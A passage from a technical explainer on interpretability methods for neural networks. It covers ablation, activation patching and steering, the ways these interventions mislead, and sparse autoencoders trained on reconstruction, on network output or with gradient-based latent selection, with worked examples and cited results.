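Suppose one coordinate of a language model's activation is 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular, and the two cases are equally common. The next layer subtracts 10, and the model writes a plural verb if the result is positive. The table shows what each of the five most common interventions does when the subject is plural.

| Intervention | New value of the coordinate | Result in the next layer |
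|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10 |
| Mean ablation | 10 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | 9 or 11, at random | −1 or 1 |
| Activation patching from a singular sentence | 9 | −1 |
| Steering by +2 | 13 | 3 |

Zero ablation has by far the largest effect, but the effect is misleading. It pushes the model strongly towards a singular verb whatever the subject is, because the next layer was trained on values near 10. A positive result shows that later layers depend on the coordinate, but they may depend mainly on its constant part, which carries no information. The problem is smaller for SAE latents, since most are zero on most tokens.

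Mean ablation replaces the coordinate with its average, so it removes the information about the subject and keeps the constant. If the model gets worse, the variation in the coordinate matters on the inputs tested. But the average can be a value that never occurs. For example, if a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't represent any day.

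Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the coordinate's value with its value on another input chosen at random. If the output barely changes over many such swaps, the model's behaviour on those inputs doesn't depend on the information in the coordinate, at least while the rest of the network is intact. If the output does change, the behaviour depends on some of that information, but random swaps don't show which part.

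Activation patching replaces a coordinate's value with its value on another input, which the researcher chooses for a specific reason. If two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and swapping the coordinate's value switches the verb, then the coordinate carries information about grammatical number that can change the answer. A researcher can also disrupt many activations and restore just one to see whether that brings back the original behaviour. The experiment on Gemma 2 2B used similar logic when it removed SAE errors and then restored 25 latents in later layers. A negative result shows only that the change didn't affect the output in that pair of contexts.

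A positive steering result shows that the added direction can affect the output, but the network may not normally produce its output that way. In the earlier example, the network adds x and y, and its data all lie on the curve y = sin x. An SAE latent for the stretch of the curve near x = 1 would have a direction of about (0.77, 0, 0.64, 0) in the space of the four neurons. Adding one unit of this direction raises the output by about 1.4, as one would expect from a latent that stands for larger sums, even though no weight in the network depends on the curve.

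A failure to steer is even weaker evidence, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, strength or combination of directions. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), some concepts were present in a model's middle layers, but steering them there had no effect on the output. Steering worked only in late layers, where the concept's direction lined up with the output tokens. The degree of alignment predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Steering a concept in a middle layer could fail even if the concept is an input to a computation that the model hasn't finished.

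### How interventions mislead

All five interventions can create combinations of activations that the network never produces by itself. Even resample ablation, which uses only real values, puts part of one sentence's activation into another's. Later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the feature.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, measured how much this can matter. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from telescope images and other data. One of its inputs is a mask marking where the survey's software detected an object. The software misses 3.7 percent of its targets. None of the 184 real misses that Kendiukhov examined had a blank mask, although blanking the mask is the obvious way to simulate a miss. Blank masks made the error in the galaxies' average estimated redshift, a measure of distance,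 three to four times as large as masks copied from real misses did.

Large interventions are a particular problem because they can look more successful even when a random direction would have much of the same effect. Shifting the mask by 25 pixels cut AION-1's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79 percent, although the image was unchanged. Kendiukhov then added a direction to the activations to reverse the drop. At one strength, this direction recovered 46 percent of the lost brightness, while a random direction of the same length recovered 5 percent. At twice that strength, the chosen direction recovered 89 percent and the random one 66 percent.

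Ablation can also miss a part that the network uses, if another part takes over when it is removed. Suppose the output is the larger of two numbers, and two parts of the network each supply a 1. Removing either part leaves the output at 1, so each looks useless, but removing both reduces it to 0. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found this effect in GPT2-small while examining how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". After the experimenters removed the attention heads that copy "Mary" into the prediction, other heads did much of the copying instead.

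The opposite problem arises when parts cancel. If one part adds 3 to a token's logit and another subtracts 3, removing either changes the logit by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A researcher who tests only the pair would conclude that neither matters, while one who tests them separately would think the output depends heavily on both. GPT2-small also has heads of this kind, which lower the correct name's logit. Testing parts singly and in groups helps, but there are too many possible groups to test them all, so some methods for decomposing weights search for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

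Patching a single direction can produce a subtler illusion, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. Later layers read the second, but it is always 0. Neither coordinate passes any information about the subject to the output.

Now patch from a plural sentence, (1, 0), into a singular one, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The method replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v:

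(−1, 0) + [v · (1, 0) − v · (−1, 0)] v = (−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes according to the subject of the sentence that supplied the patch. The diagonal therefore appears to carry number, but patching along it works only because it combines the first coordinate, which varies but has no effect on the output, with the second, which affects the output but never varies without a patch. Patching both coordinates completely gives (1, 0), which does not change the output. Such a full patch is a useful check, especially when a researcher has found a direction by searching for the largest patching effect, because that search favours combinations like this one.

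A direction can also pass a test because it is close to one that the network uses. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the "blue square" latent lies halfway between the directions for blue and square. Adding one unit of it raises both by about 0.71, so later layers respond as if the object were bluer and squarer, as we would expect from the latent's label. The latent therefore meets both of Cao's conditions, even though the network reads colour and shape separately and has no unit for blue squares.

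### Reading a feature and writing it

The best direction for detecting a feature is often not the best one for changing it. This follows from geometry whenever features overlap. Take two features with directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), present in amounts a₁ and a₂. The activation is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ = (a₁ + 0.6a₂, 0.8a₂)

Projecting x onto f₁ gives a₁ + 0.6a₂, which mixes in the second feature. To read the first feature alone, a probe needs a direction r₁ whose dot product with f₁ is 1 and with f₂ is 0. That direction is r₁ = (1, −0.75), because 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The equivalent direction for the second feature is r₂ = (0, 1.25).

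Suppose a researcher now steers with r₁, because it is the perfect probe. The amounts of the two features change by

r₁ · r₁ = 1 + 0.5625 ≈ 1.56

r₂ · r₁ = 1.25 × (−0.75) ≈ −0.94

The researcher wanted to raise the first feature by 1 and leave the second unchanged, but adding r₁ raises the first by 1.56 and lowers the second by 0.94. Adding f₁ would have had the intended effect. So r₁ can be used to read the first feature without interference from the second, but changing only the first feature requires adding f₁. The two directions are the same only if the features are at right angles, and under superposition at least some features are not.

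This helps to explain why steering often uses a simple method, subtracting the average activation without a feature from the average activation with it. If f₁ and f₂ occur independently, f₂ contributes equally to both averages and cancels, leaving a multiple of f₁. If they tend to occur together, some of f₂ remains in the difference, and steering will change both.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that tried to make three vision language models report, say, a blue triangle in place of a red square. Steering with the directions of ordinary probes succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of cases. Constraining the probes with principal component analysis raised success to between 18 and 47 percent, depending on the model. The models had encoded the information, but the original probes' directions were of little use for changing it.

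Networks may also hold several copies of the same information. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a hypothetical attention layer, similar to real ones, that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current token's vector. If toxicity has direction v, the current token's toxicity lies along v, but the previous token's lies along Av, where A is the matrix that transforms the copy. A toxicity probe trained on the last token of many prompts could rely entirely on Av if that token is always harmless. But the model's next token might depend more on v, in which case removing Av would do little.

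A direction that reliably distinguishes text with a concept from text without it can suppress that concept when used for steering. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in the outputs of individual attention heads in three language models. When these directions were added, heads later in the network that detect the concept responded as if it were absent. Torop and colleagues used this response to decide which directions to reverse, which improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9 and 138 percent.

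The effect in those cases was consistent across inputs, so the directions did have a causal role, though not the one you would predict from a detector. In other failures, the effect varies between inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering worked on average with all seven kinds of prompt they tried, but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. It was more reliable when the examples used to build the steering direction all pointed roughly the same way. Steering can therefore work on average even when a behaviour has no single direction.

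### Latents that detect inputs and latents that change outputs

An SAE learns separate directions for reading a feature (in the encoder) and writing it (in the decoder). But researchers usually label latents by the text that activates them, then use those labels to choose which latents to steer with.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both what activates a latent and how it affects the output, using latents from two Gemma 2 models. They first multiplied a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens it directly promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they greatly increased the latent's activation after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce a token from the list.

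One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no obvious effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its list consisted of forms of the word "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

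These examples fit a broader pattern. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Very few scored highly on both. A researcher who chooses latents by what activates them will therefore often choose ones that steer poorly.

A low output score doesn't mean that the model ignores a latent. Strengthening the "primary" latent made the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary". That is a sensible use of information about an input word, but the output score doesn't reflect it because the test counts only the tokens on the latent's own list. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have intermediate roles. The output score is good for finding latents that act directly on the next token, but a network uses other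 latents too.

Choosing latents with high output scores improves steering. The average number of listed tokens in a short generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while random subsets of the same size brought no improvement. This comparison is slightly circular because the output score is based on the same token lists.

Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades the steered text. They reported a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results for SAEs, but part of this came from their own replication starting at a higher score. In that replication, selection raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. Asking the model to write about the concept scored 1.07 in both. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that replacing some of the highest-ranked latents with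 lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried to predict a latent's role from weights alone. They multiplied its encoder weights by the model's input embeddings to see which tokens tend to activate it, and its decoder direction by the output weights to see which tokens it promotes. They also multiplied the decoder direction by the next attention layer's weights to see whether an active latent would change what a token attends to or how much attention that token receives from others.

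In Llama 3.1 8B, few latents in the early layers promoted a coherent group of tokens, but over half in the final layer did. Latents that recognised a coherent group of input tokens were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. In the Gemma 2 models, both kinds of latent were most common near the start and the end. These models use the same matrix for input embeddings and output weights, so the two measurements are hard to separate. This may also make Arad and colleagues' scores harder to interpret, because they calculated them only for Gemma models.

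Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by setting one latent to zero at a time. They paired each latent predicted to promote certain tokens with a control latent that was active at the same place and had a decoder direction of the same length, but had no coherent group of tokens. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, zeroing the first latent changed the logit of its main token more than zeroing the control did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control.

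In a similar test, removing latents predicted to change what a token attends to altered the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing comparable latents, again comparing medians. The latents predicted to affect attention may have no recognisable connection to any token, so a description of the text that activates them could miss their main effect.

This is good evidence that the weights can be used to predict where a latent's effect will appear. It doesn't show that these latents matter more overall, because the experiments tested for each effect at the location predicted from the weights, on the text that activated the latent most strongly. The latents also came from SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations. Reading the weights can sort these latents by their effects, but it can't recover a feature that the SAE never learned.

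### Fifteen dictionaries for an astronomy model

Researchers rarely train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and compare how well each one works in an intervention. Kendiukhov did this with 15 SAEs trained on the activations of one layer of AION-1. The SAEs had between 2,048 and 32,768 latents, with 16, 32 or 64 active at a time, and some differed only in their random seed. For each SAE, Kendiukhov built a steering direction from the latents that best distinguished correct masks from shifted ones, then measured how much of the lost brightness each direction could restore when all the directions had the same length.

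| Steering direction | Lost brightness restored |
|---|---|
| Random | 13% |
| SAEs, worst to best | 26–75% |
| SAEs, median | 52% |
| Difference between average activations | 64% |
| Principal components | 68–73% |

All 15 SAEs beat the random direction, so their latents contained something relevant. But 13 did worse than the difference between the average activations with correct and shifted masks, which takes one subtraction to compute.

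Reconstruction error didn't predict which SAEs would steer well. The SAE with the best reconstruction left 2.3 percent of the variance unexplained and restored 54 percent of the brightness. The one that steered best left 6.7 percent unexplained, which was worse than average, and only about a tenth of its latents were ever active. Thirty-two principal components left 24 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.2 percent for an SAE with 32 active latents, yet they steered better than all but one of the SAEs.

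The random seed also made a large difference. Three SAEs of the same size and sparsity restored 63, 64 and 46 percent. That spread is wider than the gap between the median SAE and the simple difference of averages, so a researcher who trained only one SAE could have concluded either that SAEs are worth using or that they aren't.

The study covers one unusual model, one layer and one behaviour. The difference of averages also had an advantage, since it was built for the contrast being tested, while the SAEs had to represent everything else in the activations too. Kendiukhov chose latents by when they were active, which Arad and colleagues found to be a poor guide to their effects. The same dictionaries might have done better if the latents had been chosen by their effects on outputs, but that wouldn't make reconstruction error a better guide to which dictionary to use. The editing tests on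 Gemma 2 2B also showed that better reconstruction need not bring better control, since partly random dictionaries did about as well as fully trained ones.

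## Training a dictionary on the network's output

Researchers can train an SAE to preserve the network's output, instead of training it on squared error and testing its latents afterwards. Braun and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called it end-to-end training.

### How end-to-end training works

The SAE has the same encoder and decoder as before, and only the loss changes. Each training step has four parts:

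1. Run the network on some text and record the probabilities it predicts at every token.
2. Run it again, but replace every activation at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction.
3. Let the later layers, whose weights stay frozen, process the reconstructions and make new predictions.
4. Adjust the SAE to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, plus the usual sparsity penalty.

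The loss is therefore

loss = KL + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The loss contains no squared error. In the earlier example with one wide coordinate and one narrow one, a latent for the unused wide coordinate would leave the KL divergence unchanged and add to the sparsity penalty, so training would remove that latent. Much like the second-order formula, the loss weights mistakes by their effect on the output, but it does not require the mistakes to be small. It also includes effects on later tokens through attention, because the SAE replaces the activations of the whole passage.

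The training target is the network's own prediction, which can be quite different from the correct next token. The SAE in *ScopeSAE* lowered a model's next-token loss by 0.20. Training its decoder further with a KL term reduced the KL divergence by about 80 percent but raised the loss to 0.07 above the original model's.

### Why later layers enter the loss

An SAE can preserve a network's output while changing how the network computes it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the next layer copies each one into its own neuron, and the output depends on the sum of the two neurons. In real text, the first coordinate varies and the second is always 0. An SAE that turns (3, 0) into (0, 3) doesn't change the output, so the KL divergence is zero. But the information now passes through the second neuron, which the network never uses on real text. Tracing the effects of the SAE's latent would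 therefore describe a computation that the original network doesn't perform.

To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also penalises changes to the activations of later layers:

loss = KL + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) + β × (average of ‖âₖ − aₖ‖² over later layers k)

Here aₖ is the original activation at layer k, âₖ is the activation there when the SAE is in place, and β sets the weight of the new term. In the example, the two neurons take the values (0, 3) instead of (3, 0). The squared distance between these is 18, so the loss now penalizes the swap.

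This loss still has no term for squared error at the SAE's own layer, which should let the SAE drop patterns that the network doesn't use. This only partly works in a transformer, because the residual stream carries unused patterns forward. Dropping one therefore changes later activations too, and the new term penalises that change. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this term may encourage the SAE to learn less important features.

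### Results on GPT2-small

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on about 400 million tokens of web text. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents. The table compares three SAEs from layer 6 that raise the network's loss by similar amounts.

| Training target | L0 | Latents ever active | Increase in loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
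| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

The ordinary SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the plain end-to-end SAE to keep the increase in the network's loss the same. With around 40 active latents each, the ordinary SAE raised the loss by 0.228 and the end-to-end one by 0.099. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much text didn't noticeably help, so the extra computing time used in end-to-end training doesn't explain the gap.

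An SAE trained to preserve the network's output unsurprisingly preserves it better than an ordinary SAE. The size of the gap is more informative, because it suggests that an ordinary SAE uses a large share of its active latents for details that hardly affect predictions. The number of latents ever active is weaker evidence, because it also falls when the learning rate rises, with little loss of performance. The end-to-end SAEs had much larger gradients during training, which could explain some of the difference in dictionary size.

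The ordinary SAE seems to have used some of its capacity for feature splitting. Its directions lay closer to their nearest neighbours in the dictionary, as one would expect if it split features more. In one group, the SAE trained on the output and later layers had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "goes by", "led by", "stop by", "despised by" and so on. The network can presumably tell these phrases apart, but the SAE trained on the output and later layers preserved its predictions about as well without a latent for each.

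The new latents were no harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues scored about 200 latents from each dictionary for interpretability, comparing the ordinary SAE with the version that includes later layers. When the two had similar L0, their average scores didn't differ significantly in any of the three layers tested. When they had similar increases in loss, the new latents scored 0.08 higher in layer 2 and 0.10 higher in layer 6, with no significant difference in layer 10. Latents from random networks can also score well on tests like this, so the result shows only that the new latents are still readable.

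### A component that later layers barely use

The clearest example of unused structure comes from layer 10. Braun and colleagues plotted the latents of both dictionaries on a flat map that places similar directions close together. One region contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only 2 from the SAE trained on the output and later layers. Some of the 593 made sense individually. They had no common topic, but all of them pointed partly away from the top principal component of the layer's activations.

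That component is almost exactly the direction of the huge activations that GPT2-small produces at the first token of any text. For the end-to-end SAE, the correlation between the component's original and rebuilt values was 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at other tokens. The ordinary SAE reproduced the component accurately at all tokens.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers applied resample ablation to this component of the original network's activations at every token after the first. The KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest of the top 30 principal components. The component's exact value after the first token therefore has very little effect on the output, but the ordinary SAE tracked it because squared error penalizes reconstructing it inaccurately.

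The component may vary less after the first token than its rank suggests, because the huge first-token values account for much of its variance. If so, the KL divergence may be low partly because the swaps were small. The 593 latents may still be useful, since each points only partly away from the component and the rest of its direction may carry information the network uses. They also make up less than 2 percent of the roughly 33,000 latents that were ever active in that dictionary, so the component can't account for the whole difference between the two kinds of SAE.

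The example also comes from the layer where the later-layer term was weakest. Braun and colleagues set β to 0.05 at layer 10, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6. A higher value might have forced the SAE to keep the component.

### Different seeds and different paths

A serious weakness of plain end-to-end training is that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn quite different latents. Many dictionaries seem to give the same output, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. A reader later checked whether latents from different seeds responded to the same tokens, even if their decoder directions differed. They overlapped much less than the latents of the other two kinds of SAE.

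In the same comparison, both ordinary SAEs and those with the later-layer term learned similar latents when trained from different seeds. The design of the ordinary SAEs may explain some of their consistency. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents change with the seed, but that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the kind used here, are more stable than TopK SAEs.

In ordinary SAEs, unstable latents may not matter much, because they contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that these latents mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. The case for discounting unstable latents seems weaker for plain end-to-end SAEs. If most of the dictionary changes with the seed, some of the latents that change must help preserve the output.

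The activations in later layers also show that these SAEs make the network compute its output in an unusual way. The plain end-to-end SAE had a much higher squared error than the ordinary one at every later layer, although both raised the loss by the same amount. Part of this error arises because its reconstructions are too short. At positions after the first token, its reconstructions at layer 6 averaged 31 percent of the length of the original activations, compared with 92 percent for the ordinary SAE, and those at layer 10 averaged 15 percent.

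GPT2-small tolerates such short vectors because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. But the layers then add their outputs to the shortened stream, so those outputs make up too large a share of the total. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a layer adds (1, 0), giving (4, 4). If the SAE shrinks the stream to (0.9, 1.2), the layer receives the same input after rescaling and still adds (1, 0), but the total is (1.9, 1.2), and the first coordinate is now larger than the second. Correcting for length removed much of the error, but the ordinary SAE still did better.

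The later-layer term largely fixed this. In the last few layers, the second version's errors were almost the same as the ordinary SAE's, even though it used about half as many active latents. Many of its latents closely matched one of the ordinary SAE's, but another group matched none. For this reason, Braun and colleagues suggest starting end-to-end training from an ordinary SAE.

### Goodhart's law and the choice of text

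Braun and colleagues consider whether training on KL divergence is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. They argue that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

This is a reasonable defence of wanting a low KL divergence, but a low KL divergence doesn't establish that an SAE has found the network's features. The plain end-to-end SAE is a good counterexample, because it matched the output through unusual activations. Similarly, once the loss includes errors at later layers, low errors there are no longer independent evidence that the network is computing in its usual way. Agreement between seeds is better evidence, since nothing in the loss rewards it. The experiment at layer 10 is also better evidence, because it changed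 the original network without putting an SAE in it.

Braun and colleagues also define functional importance only over the training distribution, so capturing a direction that affects the output only on other kinds of text does nothing to lower the loss. This could matter for the refusal direction, which an ordinary SAE trained on general text failed to capture well. Training on the output wouldn't help if the text still contained few requests to refuse. It could even make the problem worse, because an ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct any variation along the refusal direction, while an end-to-end SAE can omit that variation if it doesn't change the predictions on the training text.

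### A short fine-tuning stage

End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as ordinary training on GPT2-small, and the gap can be much larger elsewhere. Researchers training ordinary SAEs can stop the network at the chosen layer, shuffle the activations and reuse them for several SAEs, none of which is possible with end-to-end training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, running the language model could take up to 48 times as much computation with end-to-end training as with ordinary training.

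Karvonen's cheaper alternative is to train the SAE on squared error for most of the run and add the KL divergence only at the end. For the last 25 million of 500 million tokens, the loss is

loss = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

plus any sparsity penalty. The factor α is the ratio of the squared error to the KL divergence, recalculated for every batch. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, α is 500 and both terms contribute equally. The total is still 200, so the sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight.

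On Gemma 2 2B, training with the short stage matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 or 160 active latents, and took about half as long. At 20 active latents, it did worse and had not finished converging. Overall, the short stage removed 20 to 50 percent of the extra loss that the SAE caused.

Smaller corrections achieved much of the same gain. Karvonen left the SAE's weights unchanged and trained a low-rank adapter, an added matrix built from a few pairs of vectors. An adapter with two pairs gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Small corrections placed after the SAE gave about 60 percent of the benefit, and combining them with fine-tuning added little. These methods therefore seem to fix the same simple error.

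This complicates the case against ordinary SAEs. If such a small correction can recover much of the lost performance, then much of the loss doesn't come from learning the wrong latents. A better score on the output can mean either that the SAE has found different features or that the old ones, slightly adjusted, now reduce performance less.

Tests of usefulness gave mixed results too. On SAEBench, fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at probing and at the editing test, which tries to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city, but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. For TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and less consistent, and performance on the editing test got slightly worse.

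SAEs with full end-to-end training did notably worse than ordinary ones on several tests, including editing, although their effect on the loss was similar. Karvonen suspects that training on consecutive, unshuffled tokens may be the cause, though increasing the batch size from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference. He also suggests that end-to-end latents may be more faithful to the model but harder to interpret with current tests. That would explain the poor probing results better than the poor editing results, since the editing test measures what the model does after a change.

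However, these runs didn't quite test the original method, because they kept squared error at the SAE's own layer throughout. Braun and colleagues had left that error out so that the SAE could discard unused patterns.

### Larger models

Google's interpretability team has since used the short fine-tuning stage on some of the SAEs it released for Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added an adjustable weight for the KL term and treated α as a constant when calculating gradients. Otherwise α KL would equal the squared error, and the KL divergence would have no influence on training. They don't report separate results for the fine-tuned SAEs.

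In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used output-trained dictionaries in all 28 layers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at once. Each dictionary learns only the difference between the reasoning model's MLP and the MLP of the ordinary maths model it came from. This difference is much easier to learn than a whole MLP, and an average of 0.1 to 10 active latents per layer was enough. The combined model usually recovered 50 to 90 percent of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. Its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 9 to 14 percent of tokens, compared with 28.5 percent without the dictionaries.

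With a dictionary in every layer, one layer could compensate for another's errors, and the final output would not reveal them. Hu and colleagues therefore added a "bridging loss" to the KL divergence and the squared error at each layer. To compute it, they run one of the two models up to some layer, pass the activation to the other model for the remaining layers, and compare the final prediction with the reasoning model's own.

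Without the bridging loss, the squared errors stayed low, but the KL divergence rose substantially when dictionaries replaced only some of the layers. Braun and colleagues used low squared error at later layers as a safeguard, but it may therefore not be enough to ensure that each layer's replacement does the same job as the original.

Hu and colleagues also tested some of the latents by removing them. They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 latents, or 2.4 percent of the total. Removing these latents cut the length of responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same latents in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. The training loss included no such interventions, so this is stronger evidence that the model uses these latents than a low KL divergence would be. (*Interpreting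 Language Model Parameters* (2026) also trains transcoders on the output, as a comparison for a method that decomposes weights.)

Recent work on transcoders also supports the original complaint about reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and passed each MLP's output through a trained linear map. This gave lower KL divergence than transcoders but much worse reconstruction. They concluded that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

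The comparison may unfairly favour the neurons, because their linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only on reconstruction. Karvonen's results suggest that even a small correction trained on the output can make a large difference. Another of Shabalin and Piotrowski's results avoids this problem. When they added further terms to the neuron-based version, the reconstruction improved but the KL divergence didn't, so the extra variance it explained had little to do with the model's predictions.

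## Using gradients and later layers to choose features

A dictionary trained on the output can match a network's predictions without showing which directions the later layers use. Gradients partly show this, because they measure how fast a quantity computed later in the network changes as the activation moves in each direction.

In the ten-neuron network that approximates x², the output is w · a, where a is the list of neuron activations and w is the list of output weights. The gradient of the output with respect to a is therefore w for every x. If a later step computes something else from the output, such as a loss, the chain rule only multiplies w by a single number, so the gradient still lies along the same line. Principal component analysis of these gradients finds exactly one direction, the one the network uses, whereas the first principal component of the activations is a direction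 the network ignores.

A reader of the Apollo researchers' argument pointed this out, and the researchers agreed that gradients contain structure that activations lack. But gradients alone can't separate the 80,000 functions that one layer computes in their larger example. The gradients of the residual stream's 10,000 coordinates are the rows of the layer's output matrix, so they span at most 10,000 directions. Separating the functions takes a further assumption, such as sparsity.

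### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, combined the two kinds of analysis. Their method replaces a layer's coordinates with new directions in three steps:

1. Find the principal components of the activations, drop any with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to have the same variance.
2. On many inputs, calculate the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to these directions. Stack the Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its singular vectors, which rank directions by how strongly they affect the next layer.
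3. Drop the directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The method starts at the last layer and works backwards, so the next layer's features are always available. In the earlier example with one wide coordinate and one narrow one, the first step gives both the same variance. The wide coordinate doesn't affect the later computation, so the third step removes it.

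To compare the new directions with ordinary principal components, Bushnaq and colleagues graphed the links between features in neighbouring layers, then removed the weakest links until the network's performance dropped. Their first test used five small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, about 14 principal components across the five networks had no apparent role in the computation, compared with 3 of the new directions. With the new directions, the links through the attention layer were sparser in all five networks, but those through the MLP were sparser in only three.

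The method did best on small image classifiers, where it gave sparser links in every layer of all five networks. It also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several. In one classifier, setting the activation along this direction to its average for the image's true group (animal or vehicle) raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which shows that the classifier uses the direction to tell the two groups apart.

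On GPT2-small, the method improved little on principal components. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the principal components did much the same. Most other directions were hard to interpret with either method. The researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the links between the new directions before the loss rose by 0.1, but these links were only slightly sparser than those between principal components, and not in every layer.

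They suspect the problem was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models store features in superposition, no method that makes this assumption can find them all. The toy networks may have had few enough features for the assumption to hold.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the loss

An SAE can have more latents than the layer has dimensions. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the SAE and its squared-error loss but changed how it chooses active latents. Where a TopK SAE ranks latents by value alone, a gradient SAE ranks latent i by

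hᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · g|)

where hᵢ is the latent's value, dᵢ is its decoder direction and g is the gradient of the network's next-token loss. The product hᵢ|dᵢ · g| estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were set to zero. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, since typical values of |dᵢ · g| were only about 0.00002.

Suppose one latent has a value of 3 and a |dᵢ · g| of 0.000005, and another has a value of 2 and a |dᵢ · g| of 0.00003. The first scores 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and the second scores 2 × 4 = 8. If the SAE can keep only one, it keeps the second, whereas a TopK SAE would keep the first. Because the SAE must then rebuild the activation from influential latents, training should move its dictionary towards influential directions.

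On layer 7 of GPT2-small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the network's loss slightly less. The difference in steering was larger. On average, adding a gradient SAE latent's direction to the activation raised the probability of the tokens that latent most directly promotes over five times as much as adding a TopK latent's direction did. It also disturbed other tokens less. The strongest latents had about equally large effects in both kinds of SAE, but fewer of the gradient SAE's latents had almost no effect. Three human raters found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

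The result for the loss needs some caution because the gradient depends on which token actually comes next, and this information isn't available to the network when it computes the activation. The choice of latents may therefore leak a little information about the next token into the reconstruction.

Gradient SAEs may also move feature splitting elsewhere without reducing it. Their latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than a TopK SAE's were, and the latents with the closest neighbours tended to point in the directions with the largest gradients. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether this closeness means more splitting.

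### Sparse links between latents

Even a dictionary of influential latents can be useless for tracing a computation if every latent depends on thousands of others. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore trained two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input x and one on its output y, with the loss

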